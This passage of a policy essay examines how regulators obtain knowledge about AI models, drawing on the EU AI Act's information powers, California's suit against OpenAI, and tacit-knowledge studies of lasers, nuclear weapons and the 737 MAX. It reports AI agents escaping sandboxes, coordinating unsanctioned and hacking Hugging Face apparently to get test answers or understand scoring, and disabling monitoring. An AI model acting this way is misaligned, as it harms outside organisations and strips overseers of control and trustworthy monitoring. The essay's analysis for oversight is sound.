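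OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to California. No deaths or injuries have been reported, and no published estimate puts the damage near a billion dollars. The remaining category that might apply covers models that deceive their developer. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this evaluation wasn't designed to do that. The category also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't look up whether the company filed one. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI called on the state to strengthen its AI safety law after the attack.

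### Three accounts of the cause

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report. International Business Times UK reports that OpenAI attributed the breach to several models, primarily an internal research model that it was running with reduced safeguards. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

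These explanations mostly cover why the agents could get out of containment and why nobody stopped them. They lead directly to repairs, which engineers can make without knowing why a model tries to leave a sandbox. OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, stricter control over model weights and more monitoring.

On 20 September, soon after the repairs, an agent based on another internal research model escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to California's complaint. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If this account is right, OpenAI's monitoring had improved a great deal since July, but its containment had improved less.

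Investigators disagreed about what the agents were after. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents had guessed the platform might hold the test's reference solutions and had gone looking for them instead of solving the task. METR's independent investigation, published on the same day as OpenAI's report, found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

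METR had better material for this question than a victim could have had. Its subject was the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration inside OpenAI's test. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Someone with the messages can read what the agents told each other they were doing, whereas someone with only the victim's logs has to infer it from what they touched. (A model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of what drives it, so METR's "seemed" is a sensible word.)

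The disagreement affects which fix would work. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI could make sure no copy exists anywhere they might reach. If they wanted to understand the scoring, hiding the answers wouldn't help much, and an engineer would want to check whether training had rewarded models for satisfying a scorer rather than doing the task. Testing that hypothesis would take experiments like those in the medicines case. Even identifying the motive correctly wouldn't show which part of training made hundreds of agents willing to attack another company for a test score.

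An incident report under the Code would not necessarily contain what METR had. The root-cause analysis must describe the relevant outputs, which include the 70,000 messages, but a provider could summarise them in a paragraph. If an official read only that "the agents sought information about the evaluation", that summary would be accurate but consistent with both Hugging Face's explanation and METR's.

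### The AI Office's requests

When a summary isn't enough, the AI Office can send a formal request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation a provider has written under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, so officials can find out what information exists before they request it.

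The Commission's power to request information under Article 91 is broad, but it has to specify what information it requires and connect it to compliance. An official who wants to know why a model behaves as it does must therefore tie the question to a legal duty, although the duty to assess systemic risks is usually relevant. Lawyers may answer on the company's behalf, and Article 91 doesn't mention interviews with engineers. The company is responsible if its lawyers' answers are incomplete or misleading, but a careful lawyer will answer only the question as written, which may leave out the most useful facts.

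The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of the start of enforcement, on 29 August according to Mondaq and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's law firm represents providers in such dealings. Besides its questions on safety, the office sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies needn't answer a simple request about an AI system under the office's exclusive supervision. Article 91, which covers models, has no such exception.

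The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. On 9 October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, had confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Anthropic was included for reasons similar to OpenAI's. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, it had disclosed that its Claude models broke into three organisations during tests, after a testing partner mistakenly gave them real internet access.

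A second round dealt with the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* gives the fullest account of what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had occurred
- what kinds had occurred in Europe
- which models had caused them
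- how the companies had corrected their practices afterwards.

Four months after the attack, the Commission was still asking these basic questions to establish the size of the problem, and only the last one comes close to asking about fixes. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the reports did not give a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

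Incident reports are a limited way to supervise an industry. Each covers one event, or a few similar ones, each company describes its own, and nobody is obliged to explain how the events relate to each other. If three companies' agents escape in one summer, an official who wants to know whether the escapes had something in common, such as a training method or a widely used test, has to work it out from separate accounts with different levels of detail.

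KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources also date the questions about incidents to October, slightly earlier than Virkkunen did.

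### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Any formal case will have to address whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some legal experts conclude that it doesn't apply to such models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the outlet that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

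This makes sense as policy, because the exemption exists to protect research that stays in the laboratory, but it is less convincing as a reading of the law. The exemption depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, and a provider whose model escapes from a test has not done so.

The Commission would do better to rely on Article 55, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also covers risks from developing a model. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI could reply that Article 55 can't cover a model to which the Act as a whole doesn't yet apply. That reply would be weaker for any released model that took part. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that OpenAI has said the agents ran on a combination of models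 that included GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model, but the unreleased one seems to have played the larger part.

If the exemption covers escaped test models, the AI Office could have no right to ask about the model mainly responsible for the July attack, even if it had thorough records of every model that customers can use.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

American states turned to the general powers that their attorneys general hold over businesses. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, and Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The subpoena contained 16 requests, six of them almost word for word from the letter, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" through a list of sources that begins with OpenAI's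 blog post, and included anything "relating to" the events described there. A state that knows of an incident mainly through the company's account has little else to start from, and the phrase "relating to" lets it request information that the post left out.

One of Alabama's requests was for the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. This may be the most useful request any authority made, because those people may remember warnings that never reached a report. But engineers who expect their names to end up in a government file may become less willing to raise concerns in writing.

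California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month. The subpoena went beyond Hugging Face to cover cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models generally, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the attack and its response, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

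Less than seven weeks later, on 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. The complaint rests on two old, general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California argues that OpenAI broke this law by misleading people about how safely it tests models and by letting agents into other people's systems. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. Here, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

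To win on either claim, California probably won't have to show why the models behaved as they did. It can compare what OpenAI promised about its sandboxes and monitoring with what happened. This is another case in which a regulator can judge conduct without much diagnostic knowledge. That probably explains why the state could sue so soon after complaining that it lacked information.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. NPR reports that California drew on the company's disclosures. The Associated Press mentions one from early October, in which OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also mentions a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers may publish less after seeing that OpenAI's openness helped the state build its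 case.

The allegation most relevant to documentation is that OpenAI refused to give California's Attorney General detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state claims OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In reply to the subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly sent some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. California argues that, although it has enough information to sue, it cannot assess the implications or "determine appropriate fixes" at OpenAI.

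OpenAI rejects the accusation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had not stonewalled it (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI also pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned and published, and its notices to the organisations affected.

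Both sides could be describing the same events accurately, because a company can hold several long briefings and still hand over very few documents. In a briefing, officials can ask follow-up questions and may hear things that nobody wrote down. But the company chooses what to present, and officials can't search a briefing months later for a detail that turns out to matter.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and end the nuisance. Engadget reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The orders matter more than the penalties. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, though a court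 could count violations differently.

### Unreported, withheld and unknown incidents

By the time of the suit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control, according to the complaint, compared with the more than 80 it had admitted to investigators. The difference doesn't show that the company broke a duty to report. International Business Times UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. An agent that reached a public website it had no permission to visit might count as a loss of control without harming anyone, and neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a separate report on such an event. The Code's request for near misses would cover it only if it seemed connected to a serious incident.

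A lower threshold would bring in more of these minor cases, which can reveal a pattern before anyone suffers serious harm. OpenAI has accepted this in principle. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the company's framework for disclosing incidents, published on 16 September, commits it to erring towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". But this commitment is voluntary, and Reuters notes that OpenAI and other firms had previously often disclosed escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

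Withheld records are a different problem, because the authority already knows there is something to ask for. California knows the number, more than 80, and wants the details. A lower reporting threshold wouldn't settle that dispute, but a court might. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this would require the parties not to settle before trial. Even a successful demand might end in a settlement that keeps the evidence confidential, and other regulators would then learn little from it.

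A developer can't report an incident it never noticed, even under a stricter duty or a court order. OpenAI seems to have been in that position in July. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment. An ignored warning leaves a trace in someone's inbox, but a missed one may leave only raw logs that nobody has read. If agents can also switch off the monitoring, as OpenAI reported in October, even the logs may have gaps that the company doesn't know about. The evidence then has to come from outside the company, as it did when Hugging Face found the agents on its own servers.

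When a company writes "we are not aware of any other serious incidents," it can be hard for a regulator to tell whether the company applied a high threshold, held something back, or didn't look. In June, for instance, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to the complaint as Myrow describes it. California cites this against OpenAI's statement that it has identified no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about the portal hack in June, a stricter reporting duty might have alerted regulators before July. But if it found out only by reviewing its logs after the Hugging Face attack, that duty would have made no difference, and OpenAI would have needed someone watching the agents in June.

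## Why written records leave out part of what engineers know

A company that notices a fault and wants to explain it can still fail to get the explanation to the people who need it. Suppose an engineer on the medicines model suspected before release that the reward for brevity was teaching the model to leave out warnings. She may have had only an impression from reading a few hundred answers, and been unable to say which of them gave it to her. Or she could have explained it, but writing it up would have taken two days that her manager wanted for the next training run. If she did write it up, a lawyer may have cut her page down to "we balanced concision and safety". If the page was left intact, it may have gone to one official and the Polish test results to another. An official who received both might never have trained a model, and so might not see that they were related.

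Each kind of omission needs a different remedy. Most of the evidence on how often records leave out what engineers know, and why, comes from older technologies, because sociologists and accident investigators have had time to interview the people who built them.

### Copying a laser from the papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and physicists elsewhere tried to build their own. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, used the laser to study how knowledge spreads. Because a laser either works or doesn't, Collins could tell which laboratories had learned to build one.

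He asked each laboratory he found for the names of others, and so identified seven in Britain that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain.

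Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or had taken on someone who had worked there. A visit was often not enough. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why it failed, and gave up.

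The people with working lasers didn't know which details mattered, so they couldn't simply have written better instructions. One laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which another laboratory found impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. The short electrical lead that some builders copied unknowingly did matter. The circuit diagram correctly showed the connections but not the distances. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes how someone working only from the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long.

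Collins doesn't claim that building the laser from documents is impossible. The early articles were mostly meant to establish who had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some of the missing information had therefore been left out on purpose. By the time Collins wrote, a far more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American university group decided to follow it, and began by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

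In a later case, Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes "at least some" of that delay to tacit knowledge, so how much it contributed is again unclear.

A team that trains models may know no better than the laser builders which details matter. If nobody has tested whether the timing of the English safety examples in training makes a difference, the team may leave it out when it does, or present it as essential when it doesn't, even in an account that is honest and as complete as the team can make it.

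### Designing nuclear weapons

By the late 1980s, Americans had been designing nuclear weapons for more than forty years, and they had the world's fastest computers. The laser builders may not have had enough time, but the weapons designers did. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports on interviews that he and his co-author Graham Spinardi held with nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories.

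The designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, which they said still left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy came within 25 percent of it. A designer therefore had to know which parts of a program to trust for which weapon. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". New designers learned by working next to senior ones. They took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and by one estimate the country had about fifty good designers.

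The history of the first atomic bomb suggests how much an idea on paper can leave out. In 1943 physicists already had the basic design, and one of them, Eugene Wigner, advised a colleague not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because putting the bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, partly because it had also taken on the purification of plutonium and partly because problems that looked like simple engineering kept turning into research.

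Other countries then tried to copy the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, secretly gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet team still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain took five, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Those scientists could list the bomb's components, but none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode.

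Taken alone, these delays are a poor measure of tacit knowledge. Both countries first had to produce the plutonium, a huge industrial task, and the British project also had trouble getting skilled staff released from other government work. MacKenzie adds that some of the designers' testimony came out of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, so the designers had an interest in stressing how much depended on experience. MacKenzie also notes that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the knowledge were very hard to recreate.

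The failed textbook is harder to dismiss. Its author wrote for colleagues with security clearance, so he had no competitors to fear and presumably wanted the book to work. But one designer's failure is limited evidence, and someone with more time or a better way to organise the material might have got further.

### When writing it down doesn't pay

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that people call knowledge tacit far too readily. They say much of it is only uncodified, meaning that someone could write it down but nobody does because it would cost more than it returns. They add that experts may share a "codebook" they know so well that they no longer open it. A visitor who watches them work from memory may wrongly conclude that the knowledge was never written down.

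Some of the nuclear evidence fits this view quite well. For each weapon system, factories sent the designers at one laboratory 150 to 200 queries a month about whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. The factories relied on the designers' judgement because scrapping or fully testing every marked part would have cost too much. With an unlimited budget, they might have replaced much of that judgement with test results.

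The same sum explains why the engineer in the medicines case might never have written her page. If she costs the company €1,000 a day, two days of writing cost €2,000. If the page has a one in ten chance of later saving a colleague €5,000 worth of work, the company can expect to get €500 back, and her manager is right to refuse. But if the page also has a one in a hundred chance of preventing €1 million of harm to Polish users, it is worth €10,000 to them. The company pays for the writing and other people get most of the benefit, which is the usual argument for a legal duty.

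Software engineers seem to behave as the economists would predict. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) says that documentation is hard to create and quickly becomes obsolete, and that a designer's intent often survives only as oral history within a project. She distinguishes implicit context, which someone could infer from other information, from tacit context, which people may never have put into words, even for themselves. A tool can try to reconstruct implicit context from notes and messages if it has access to all of them.

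This distinction matters more now that AI can quickly write up whatever is already in a company's files. Shaw mentions several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture in which researchers used AI to work out a program's design from its code. They largely recovered its modules and dependencies, but largely failed to recover the ideas that had led to that structure. An AI system could probably produce an excellent description of the medicines model's training code in an afternoon. It would find the reward for brevity, but might find nothing about why the team had chosen that weight or what had worried the engineer.

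### Writing to satisfy a rule

If Cowan, David and Foray are right, a legal duty should bring out a good deal of knowledge, because companies can be fined for staying silent. But the duty gives them much less reason to write a useful answer. A company that only wants to avoid a fine will write the minimum that complies, and the result may resemble the formal answer about "current industry practice" that the provider of the medicines model could give in the Model Documentation Form.

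In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had recently drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod. The Nimrod Review (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft, fuel leaking onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified".

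He attributed much of this to a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. People who already believe the conclusion tend to treat the analysis as paperwork. An engineer who had looked at that part of the aircraft with the right question in mind could have described the hazard in a sentence. The finished document also did harm by giving people a reason to stop looking for hazards.

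The Model Reports that go to the AI Office are similar arguments. They are most likely to fail in the same way when a new model closely resembles one that has caused no trouble.

A legal duty can also discourage companies from writing things down. If an engineer's written account of a worry might later appear in a lawsuit, her company has to weigh that risk as well as the two days she would spend writing it, and it may prefer that she raise the worry in conversation. A duty to hand over existing documents, without a duty to create any, could therefore leave a regulator with fewer documents.

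### Answering only the question

Openly refusing to share knowledge is rare, at least among physicists. Nobody told Collins that another laboratory had turned them away, and nearly everyone said at first that visitors could look around whenever they liked. Under detailed technical questioning, some admitted that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One scientist said that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". This practice keeps information from visitors who don't know enough to ask for it.

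Collins attributes this mainly to competition. The one British laboratory that helped everybody was well ahead of the others and had little to lose. Even so, it became less accessible as enquiries increased. AI companies compete for far more than academic prestige, and few can feel as secure as that laboratory did, so they are unlikely to volunteer more.

Lawyers add a further step between the engineer and the regulator. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins reports that nobody built a TEA laser with the help of a "middle man", meaning someone who had not built one himself. Lawyers who answer requests for information and policy teams that rewrite engineers' notes are middle men in this sense. Even an honest middle man who has never trained a model may not see why it matters that nobody checked Polish, and may cut the remark because it reads awkwardly.

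If a careful editor removes a detail from the only version of a document that anyone kept, a court cannot recover it by ordering the company to produce the original, as it could with the messages that OpenAI allegedly redacted for California.

### Scattered records on the 737 MAX

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a team of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The team worked for about five months, including two weeks going through Boeing's documents. Their main concern was MCAS, software that could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, without the pilot's involvement.

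The FAA had received information about MCAS, but according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), it arrived in fragments and went to "disconnected groups", so it was difficult for anyone to recognise what the system could do. The review team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required a special paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have identified that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The team made this judgement after the crashes, when people already knew which system to examine.

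The records stopped matching the aircraft partly because Boeing changed the design during certification. Engineers first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively. They did not consistently update the safety assessments to reflect this change. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the system.

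PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summarized the findings by saying that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The finding that the information was fragmented is milder. But an official who has only one piece of the file is in much the same position whether the other pieces are hidden or held by someone else.

Records on an AI model could end up scattered in much the same way. The reward for brevity might appear in the Model Documentation Form, the English safety examples in a Model Report and the death in Kraków in an incident report, each written by a different team in a different month. Developers also change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so the documents have more chances to become inconsistent with one another.

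### Readers without the experience

Even a complete file needs a reader who can interpret it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA office responsible for Boeing probably had too few specialists on the 737 MAX, and that some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects. The office had delegated a high percentage of approvals to Boeing's own staff. The review team accepted that delegation can work if the authority stays closely involved, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans independently.

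An inexperienced reader can miss the significance of one number in the files. FAA guidance instructed test pilots to wait before correcting a fault, often one second to recognise it and three more to react. Designers seem to have treated these four seconds as a prediction of how quickly ordinary airline pilots would respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so a faulty activation would move it just over one degree in four seconds, which looked manageable.

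Unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, a test pilot knows which failure is coming. The review team found no studies that supported the guidance. It traced the three-second figure to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and it cited research in which qualified airline pilots took substantially longer. Everyone involved could read the number, but knowledge of the conditions under which it held had been lost. A safety threshold that an AI developer carries over from a smaller model could mislead officials and the developer's own newer staff in the same way.

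An experienced reader can sometimes see what the writers of a record missed. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told Collins that he once recognised that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience. But he had the laser in front of him, and experienced people may lose some of their advantage when they have only documents. Shaw describes a chemical plant that had moved its operators into a central control room. The managers found they had less control than expected, because the operators had been anticipating problems from smells and changes of sound as they walked through the plant.

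### Which training knowledge a duty could bring out

The table applies this to model training, showing why each kind of knowledge tends to be missing and how much of it a legal duty to document would probably recover.

| What engineers know | Why it is missing from the record | What a duty would probably bring out |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources, reward weights and settings | It is in the company's files, but competitors would like to have it | Most of it, if the reader must keep it confidential |
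| Experiments that failed | Writing them up takes time and rarely benefits the company | A good deal, if engineers write at the time |
| Reasons for a choice | Same, and people forget; sometimes there was no reason | Some, along with reasons that people make up afterwards |
| A sense that a model is slightly off | The engineer can't yet say what prompts it | The fact that someone had it, and perhaps later a test |
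| The point at which warmth becomes flattery | The team learned the standard by working together | Examples and borderline cases |
| The effect of a new reward on this model | Nobody knows until someone tries it | Nothing until someone runs the experiment |

The first three rows fit the economists' view and contain what an investigator most needs to find a cause. If the provider of the medicines model had recorded its trial runs with the brevity reward, nobody would have needed a master engineer's intuition to suspect that reward. A law may therefore be able to get more diagnostic knowledge recorded than the laser and bomb studies suggest.

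Collins's view fits the rows on impressions and shared standards better. A long list of borderline answers would help an official learn where the team draws the line between warmth and flattery, but the official would still have to judge any answer not on the list. The last row, which matters a great deal when choosing a fix, fits neither view, because knowledge that nobody has is neither tacit nor uncodified.

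### Rebuilding a result from the paper

Machine learning researchers have tested fairly directly how much a skilled reader can get from a written account. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with about 64 percent, as he reported in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). For 50 of the papers, he also contacted the authors. He reproduced about 85 percent of the papers whose authors replied, but only about 4 percent of those whose authors didn't.

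That gap seems much like the laser builders' need for a phone call. But the replies probably don't account for all of it, because authors whose work is sound and fresh in their minds may also be more likely to answer. The results also depend on the skills of the one man who made the attempts.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measures partial success at reproducing research papers. It covers 20 papers from a leading conference and divides each into many small tasks, using marking schemes that its developers worked out with the papers' authors. Machine learning PhD students and graduates tried to reproduce three of the papers, and their best attempts averaged 41 percent after 48 hours. Some of the shortfall must come from the time limit rather than from gaps in the papers. But participants also received notes from the papers' authors clarifying unclear points, so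 they weren't working from the papers alone.

The best AI system at the time scored 21 percent across all 20 papers, but that figure is long out of date. By the end of 2025, the developers of the AI system DeepCode reported that it beat the human experts on a version of the test that marks the code without running it. If AI systems keep improving at this, a regulator with few engineers could have a written account checked much more cheaply, though retraining a leading model would still cost too much.

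A team can also reproduce a result without being able to diagnose a fault. Suppose an outside team followed the medicines provider's account and trained a model that was just as helpful and wrote equally short answers. By the usual standard, it would have reproduced the result. But its model might give the warnings in Polish because the team had used slightly different safety examples and had no reason to think the difference mattered. The laboratory with the banister rail also reproduced a result and learned that the precise curve was unnecessary, but it did not learn why the laser worked.

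A nuclear test showed weapons designers the total effect of everything that had happened in the explosion. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that several models could explain the same result. Each might fit that test but be "completely wrong" in other circumstances. A developer who wants to predict what a fix will do has the same problem, because the prediction requires a model that holds in circumstances other than those already observed.

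A rebuilt model that did have the fault would be far more useful, because the team could experiment on it. A failed attempt can also be informative, because it makes people argue about what they had taken for granted. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, studied psychologists who repeat each other's experiments and found that the work makes them reflect on what counts as the same experiment and on the role of skill and experience. An AI developer that had to explain to outsiders how to repeat just its reinforcement learning would probably remember several settings that nobody had thought to write down.

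## Judging a model and ordering a correction from the record

Even after reading every record on a model, an official will usually know less about it than the engineers who trained it. How much this matters depends on what the law lets the official do, because some decisions require far less diagnostic knowledge than others.

### The AI Office's powers after reading

The AI Office can test a model itself as well as review its documentation. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this in two situations, once the office has consulted a board of member states' representatives. The office may test a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if it has first requested information and the provider's answers were insufficient. It may also test models in the most capable class to investigate systemic risks to the EU.

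The Commission's scientific panel can prompt an investigation of systemic risk by sending the office a "qualified alert". Its members may also carry out evaluations, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission appoint them without inviting applications. This could bring in experience that officials lack. But when assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract with the provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the people with the most recent knowledge of a company's training methods are likely to have had one.

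Officials may ask for broad access, including the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may ask for everything the provider's own employees can reach, and have the provider switch off logging that would show what they tested. But the regulation doesn't mention training data or earlier copies of a model. Although employees can often reach both, a provider might argue that a copy from before reinforcement learning is not the model under evaluation. In the medicines case, an investigator would want that copy first.

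Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and, for companies outside the EU, the appointment of a representative there
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

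The Commission can't request mitigation based on the documents alone, because an evaluation has to come first. If the medicines model has no systemic risk, the Commission could make its provider complete the paperwork, but Article 53 doesn't require a model to give sound advice. The Commission could in theory withdraw the model, since the only condition is that this be "necessary and appropriate", but taking a whole model off the market over one fault in Polish would be hard to defend.

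These measures are legally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence initially appears to show a breach of the Act. A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer its own mitigation measures, which the Commission may make binding.

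Neither text limits how specific a request for mitigation may be. The Commission could ask for a lower risk of misuse or for a particular change to a reward signal. The main obstacle to the more specific request is that the Commission doesn't know which change to ask for.

California's SB 53 gives the state much less power. The penalty section, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code*, provides only for civil penalties and does not let the state order a developer to change, restrict or withdraw a model. To avoid further penalties, a company might add a safeguard it had promised in its framework, but the state would be enforcing that promise rather than choosing a correction. This helps explain why California relied on older laws when it asked a court to order changes at OpenAI.

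### Standard, evidence, cause and forecast

To judge a model, a regulator needs a standard and evidence that the model departs from it. In the medicines case, the provider's promise and the test results in Polish would be enough, regardless of how the provider had trained the model.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of enforcement, because the office can't assess whether providers meet their obligations without reliable information on what models can do and how developers trained them. That is plainly right for a duty to document training, but information on what a model can do is often enough to judge its behaviour.

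To order the right correction, the regulator also needs to know the cause. Suppose an official reads about the brevity reward in the Model Documentation Form and orders the provider to remove the reward. If the real cause is a shortage of Polish medical text, the warnings will still be missing after the provider complies, and answers on every subject will get longer.

Even if the official has identified the right cause, they must also predict what else the correction will change. Without the brevity reward, the model might return to the long answers that users disliked and leave the warning until the sixth paragraph. Or it might warn people about harmless combinations so often that they stop reading the warnings. The provider's engineers can only partly predict these effects, even though they have seen earlier models respond to similar changes, and the official has only a 200-word rationale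 to work from.

An order that names a result avoids most of this. The AI Office might write:

> Within 60 days, the model must give the necessary warning in at least 95 percent of cases in every language it supports, on questions we choose. It must not refuse more harmless questions about medicines than it does now. We will test the model without any filter on its output.
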